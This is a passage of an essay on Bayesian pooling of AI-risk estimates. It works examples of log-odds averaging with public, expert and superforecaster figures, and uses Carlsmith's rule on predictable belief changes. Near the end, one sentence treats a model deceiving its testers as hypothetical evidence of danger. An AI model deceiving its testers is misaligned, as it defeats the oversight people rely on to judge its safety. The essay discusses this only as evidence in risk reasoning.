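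Under the corrected rule, specialists should sometimes raise their estimate of AI risk even when the public's is lower. Suppose both groups started at 1%, and the specialists' evidence took them to 20%. If the public is still at 1%, it has found no evidence either way, so the specialists should stay at 20%. If the public has reached 15% from good evidence of its own, the specialists should move up to 81%. Nobody should believe the 81%, because poll respondents have little separate evidence and nothing shows that their percentages are accurate. But anyone who averages the two estimates is assuming that the public's opinion rests mostly on the same evidence as the specialists'.

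Averaging your estimate with someone else's takes in their starting assumptions as well as their evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that you might want only the evidence. For example, a specialist could learn from a nurse how hospitals fail without adopting the nurse's general expectation that life will go on as before.

### What the public's answers would do to an estimate

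The table averages log-odds because, for estimates below 50%, this never gives a higher result than averaging probabilities, so it favors the argument for lowering specialists' estimates. It uses two lay estimates from the same Rethink Priorities survey, the most common answer (around 1%) and the median (about 15%). A public weight of 0.05 gives the specialist's own reasoning 19 times as much weight as the public's, and 0.5 weights them equally.

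| Specialist | Public | Result with w = 0.05 | Result with w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 15% | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| 3% | 15% | 3.3% | 6.9% |

The first row can be checked by hand. A credence of 20% has log-odds of −1.386, and 1% has log-odds of −4.595. With w = 0.05:

(0.95 × −1.386) + (0.05 × −4.595) = −1.547

That corresponds to odds of 0.213 to 1, or 17.6%.

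A larger w moves the specialist's estimate further, but the direction depends on which public figure they use. The third row uses 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament. If the public's answer is 15%, an expert at 3% who defers to the public should raise their estimate, and one who treats the public as an equal should more than double it.

The public's third answer, 1 in 30 million, would lower the specialist's estimate far more when averaging log-odds. Even with w = 0.05, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 10%, and with w = 0.5 it would fall to about 1 in 11,000. Averaging probabilities instead would give 19% and 10%, almost the same as if the public had answered 1%. The warning about unreliable sources applies here. The figure depends so heavily on how the pollster asked that a specialist who averages log-odds should leave it out.

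### Choosing the weight

The formulas don't supply w, but we can check whether a given value is reasonable by converting it into a likelihood ratio. Averaging log-odds has the same effect as multiplying the specialist's odds by

(lay odds ÷ specialist's odds)^w

For a specialist at 20% and a public at 1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 when w is 0.05 and 0.20 when w is 0.5. Giving the public equal weight (w = 0.5) therefore means believing that it was five times as likely to answer 1% if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. In the earlier illustration, the ratio was 0.89 for a public that barely responds to the danger and 0.33 for one that responds strongly, which correspond to weights of about 0.04 and 0.34. Equal weight would require a public even more sensitive to the danger than the second, and the polls give little sign of that.

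A single weight is also crude, because lay people may judge some parts of the question better than others. The public has been less accurate than experts about AI progress, but many people know a lot about how institutions behave. Dietrich and List show that linear pooling can't use different weights for different events, because the combined probabilities may not add up.

A specialist can combine opinions one step at a time. Suppose the specialist thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes 20% overall. A lay person puts these chances at 20% and 5%, which makes 1%. The specialist might ignore the lay view on the first step, where there is good reason to doubt the forecast of slow progress, and give it equal weight on the second. Averaging the log-odds of 25% and 5% gives 11.7%, and 80% of that is 9.4%. Giving the lay person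 equal weight on the whole question would have produced 4.8%, about half as much, because the lay forecast of slow progress would also have counted.

### Four positions

The table compares four positions open to a specialist whose estimate is 20%. The premises are those of the original argument: (1) the public and broad elites rank AI low, (2) a low ranking reflects a low probability estimate, (3) their judgment contains information specialists haven't used, and (4) the way the field recruits and its members talk among themselves inflates specialists' estimates.

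| Position | What it needs | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No movement | Premise 4 false or already allowed for, and at least one of premises 1 to 3 false | 20% |
| Small movement | Premises 1 and 2, and a weak form of premise 3 | About 18% |
| Large movement towards informed outsiders | Premise 4, or a version of premise 3 about those outsiders | About 7% to 10% |
| Large movement towards the public | Premises 1 and 2, and a strong form of premise 3 | About 5% |

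The best argument for specialists keeping their estimates is that most people would have given the same answers whether or not AI was dangerous. Specialists can already see whatever warnings the public has seen, and the polls don't give a consistent credence to move towards. Philosophers who hold what Elkin and Pettigrew call the right reasons view would go further. They say that when two equals reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, their opinions cancel out, and whoever read the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion. But premise 4 still applies to specialists, because it doesn't depend on what the public knows.

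The strongest reason for a specialist to move slightly is that they can hardly be certain the public's judgment is worthless. Suppose they are 90% sure that it is, and think there is a 10% chance that it deserves equal weight with their own. Only one of these cases can be true, so the right method is to average the probabilities. If the public's estimate is 1%, the specialist's estimate of 20% falls to about 18.5% (90% of 20% plus 10% of 4.8%). If the public's estimate is 15%, it falls to 19.7%, a change too small to notice in a figure this uncertain. Someone who thinks selection is real but weak could make a correction of similar size without looking at any poll.

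There is a case for specialists to move their estimates a long way towards those of informed outsiders, whatever the public thinks. Many superforecasters have a record of good judgment on other questions, have read at least some of the arguments, and don't have jobs that depend on the danger being real. Specialists know more about AI, but they can't show that they are better at estimating the chance of catastrophe. This is a good reason to give the two groups' estimates roughly equal weight.

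How far the specialist moves then depends on which outsiders they choose and what event the 20% refers to. If it means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' 2022 median was 2.13%, and giving both estimates equal weight yields 6.9%. If it means extinction or permanent disempowerment, the AI researchers' median of 5% is a better match, and equal weight yields 10.3%. Critics sometimes average the 20% with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, which is a narrower event, so the result doesn't estimate the probability of either event.

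This position has weak points too. The superforecasters gave their figures four years ago and have since come to expect AGI sooner. Many sceptics distrust any long theoretical argument, so their doubts may be weak evidence against this one. A specialist who moves towards outsiders' estimates also shouldn't apply the full correction for selection, because both adjustments account for the same missing people, those who heard the arguments and weren't convinced.

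It makes most sense for specialists to move their estimates far towards the public's if informed outsiders are also an unusual group. People who enter forecasting tournaments enjoy putting numbers on strange events, and anyone who spends weeks on AI risk already thinks it deserves that time. Only a random sample of adults avoids this kind of selection. If specialists and forecasters share an error that comes from taking arguments about AI risk seriously at all, only people outside the discussion could reveal it.

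But this requires ordinary people to be reliable judges of a question most of them have barely considered, and their errors to be fairly independent of one another. Counting everyone equally probably appeals partly because it seems fair. Dietrich and List distinguish a pooled opinion that represents people fairly from one that tracks the truth, and equal weights suit the first aim better when some people know more than others. Equal weighting can also raise estimates. If the public's answer is 15%, it lowers the specialist's estimate only to 17.4% and raises the estimate of the tournament's typical AI expert to 6.9%. Critics who want specialists to defer to the public would have to accept both changes.

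On the evidence, public opinion is a reason for specialists to change their estimates slightly at most. They have reason to move much further towards the estimates of informed outsiders, if they haven't already done so.

### Estimates that already allow for other people

Some specialists have already adjusted their estimates toward the public's, so their published figures include some deference. For example, a specialist whose own reasoning supports 35% might give the public's estimate of 1% a weight of 0.2, average the log-odds, and publish the result, about 20%. A reader who also thinks 0.2 is the right weight, and applies it to the published figure, gets 11%. The public's estimate now has a total weight of 0.36 (the reader's 0.2, plus the specialist's 0.2 of the remaining 0.8), although both the specialist and the reader thought it should be 0.2.

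Double counting can also happen without anyone consulting a poll. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that when two experts start from the same base rate, averaging their forecasts counts the base rate twice and pulls the result too far towards it. For AI, the shared base rate might be the long record of failed predictions of the end of the world.

Surveys could show which specialists have already deferred by asking for both of the credences Lewis distinguishes, one based on the respondent's own reasoning and one that also takes other people's views into account. Until surveys do this, a reader should correct only the estimates of specialists who say they haven't deferred, or make a smaller correction to everyone's.

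### If the public is going to change its mind

The worked cases treat the public's view as fixed, but many specialists expect people to become more worried as AI improves. In a 2023 essay on predictable changes in belief, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that your credence now must equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Otherwise you are ignoring something you already expect to learn.

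The rule lets you predict which way your estimate will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them more confident. A 1% chance of dropping to zero balances that small, likely rise. In Carlsmith's AI example, written long before GPT-6 existed, you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and you would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should then be 42%, and there is no reason to wait for the release before you start worrying.

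Suppose someone gives the public's estimate of 1% the same weight as a specialist's 20%, and so arrives at 4.8%. They also think there is a 60% chance that the public's estimate will settle at 15% within a few years. If it does and nothing else changes, their own estimate will rise to 17.4%. Otherwise it will still be 4.8%. Their estimate today should be the weighted average of the two, 12.3%, because they can't give full weight to the public's present estimate while expecting it to rise.

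Specialists who expect the public to come to agree with them face the same constraint. Suppose a specialist puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks the public will be alarmed by 2030 with probability 90% if catastrophe is coming and 75% if it isn't. Alarm is then 78% likely overall. If the public does become alarmed, the specialist's estimate should rise only to 23%, and if the public is still calm, it should fall to 9%. Carlsmith accepts that growing agreement from the rest of the world can be evidence of danger, but the more confidently a specialist predicted that agreement, the less it can raise their estimate.

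A consistent forecaster also gives at most a 50% chance that their estimate of a risk will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Someone who really put extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million could give at most a 1 in 300,000 chance that their estimate would ever reach 1%. Few of the graduates who gave such answers can have been that sure, which is another reason not to average their answers into a specialist's estimate.

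Carlsmith broke the rule himself in 2021, when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

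Growing worry can be reasonable, as he shows with the example of a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. If it jumps to 50% instead, you must have learned something else or been wrong beforehand. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless may similarly expect to become a little more worried before feeling safe.

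Carlsmith also warns people who are nearly certain of doom that someone who puts it at 99.99% must think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%. He recalls overhearing a worried person say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, and he objects that evidence doesn't work that way. If seeing a model deceive its testers would raise a specialist's estimate, seeing a model pass the same test honestly should lower it, though perhaps by much less.

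He doesn't think anyone should cling to an old number to look consistent. A specialist whose estimate is 90% implies at most a 20% chance that it will ever drop to 50%. If that specialist decides that selection and one-sided reading had inflated the estimate, they should say "oops" and go straight to the lower figure.
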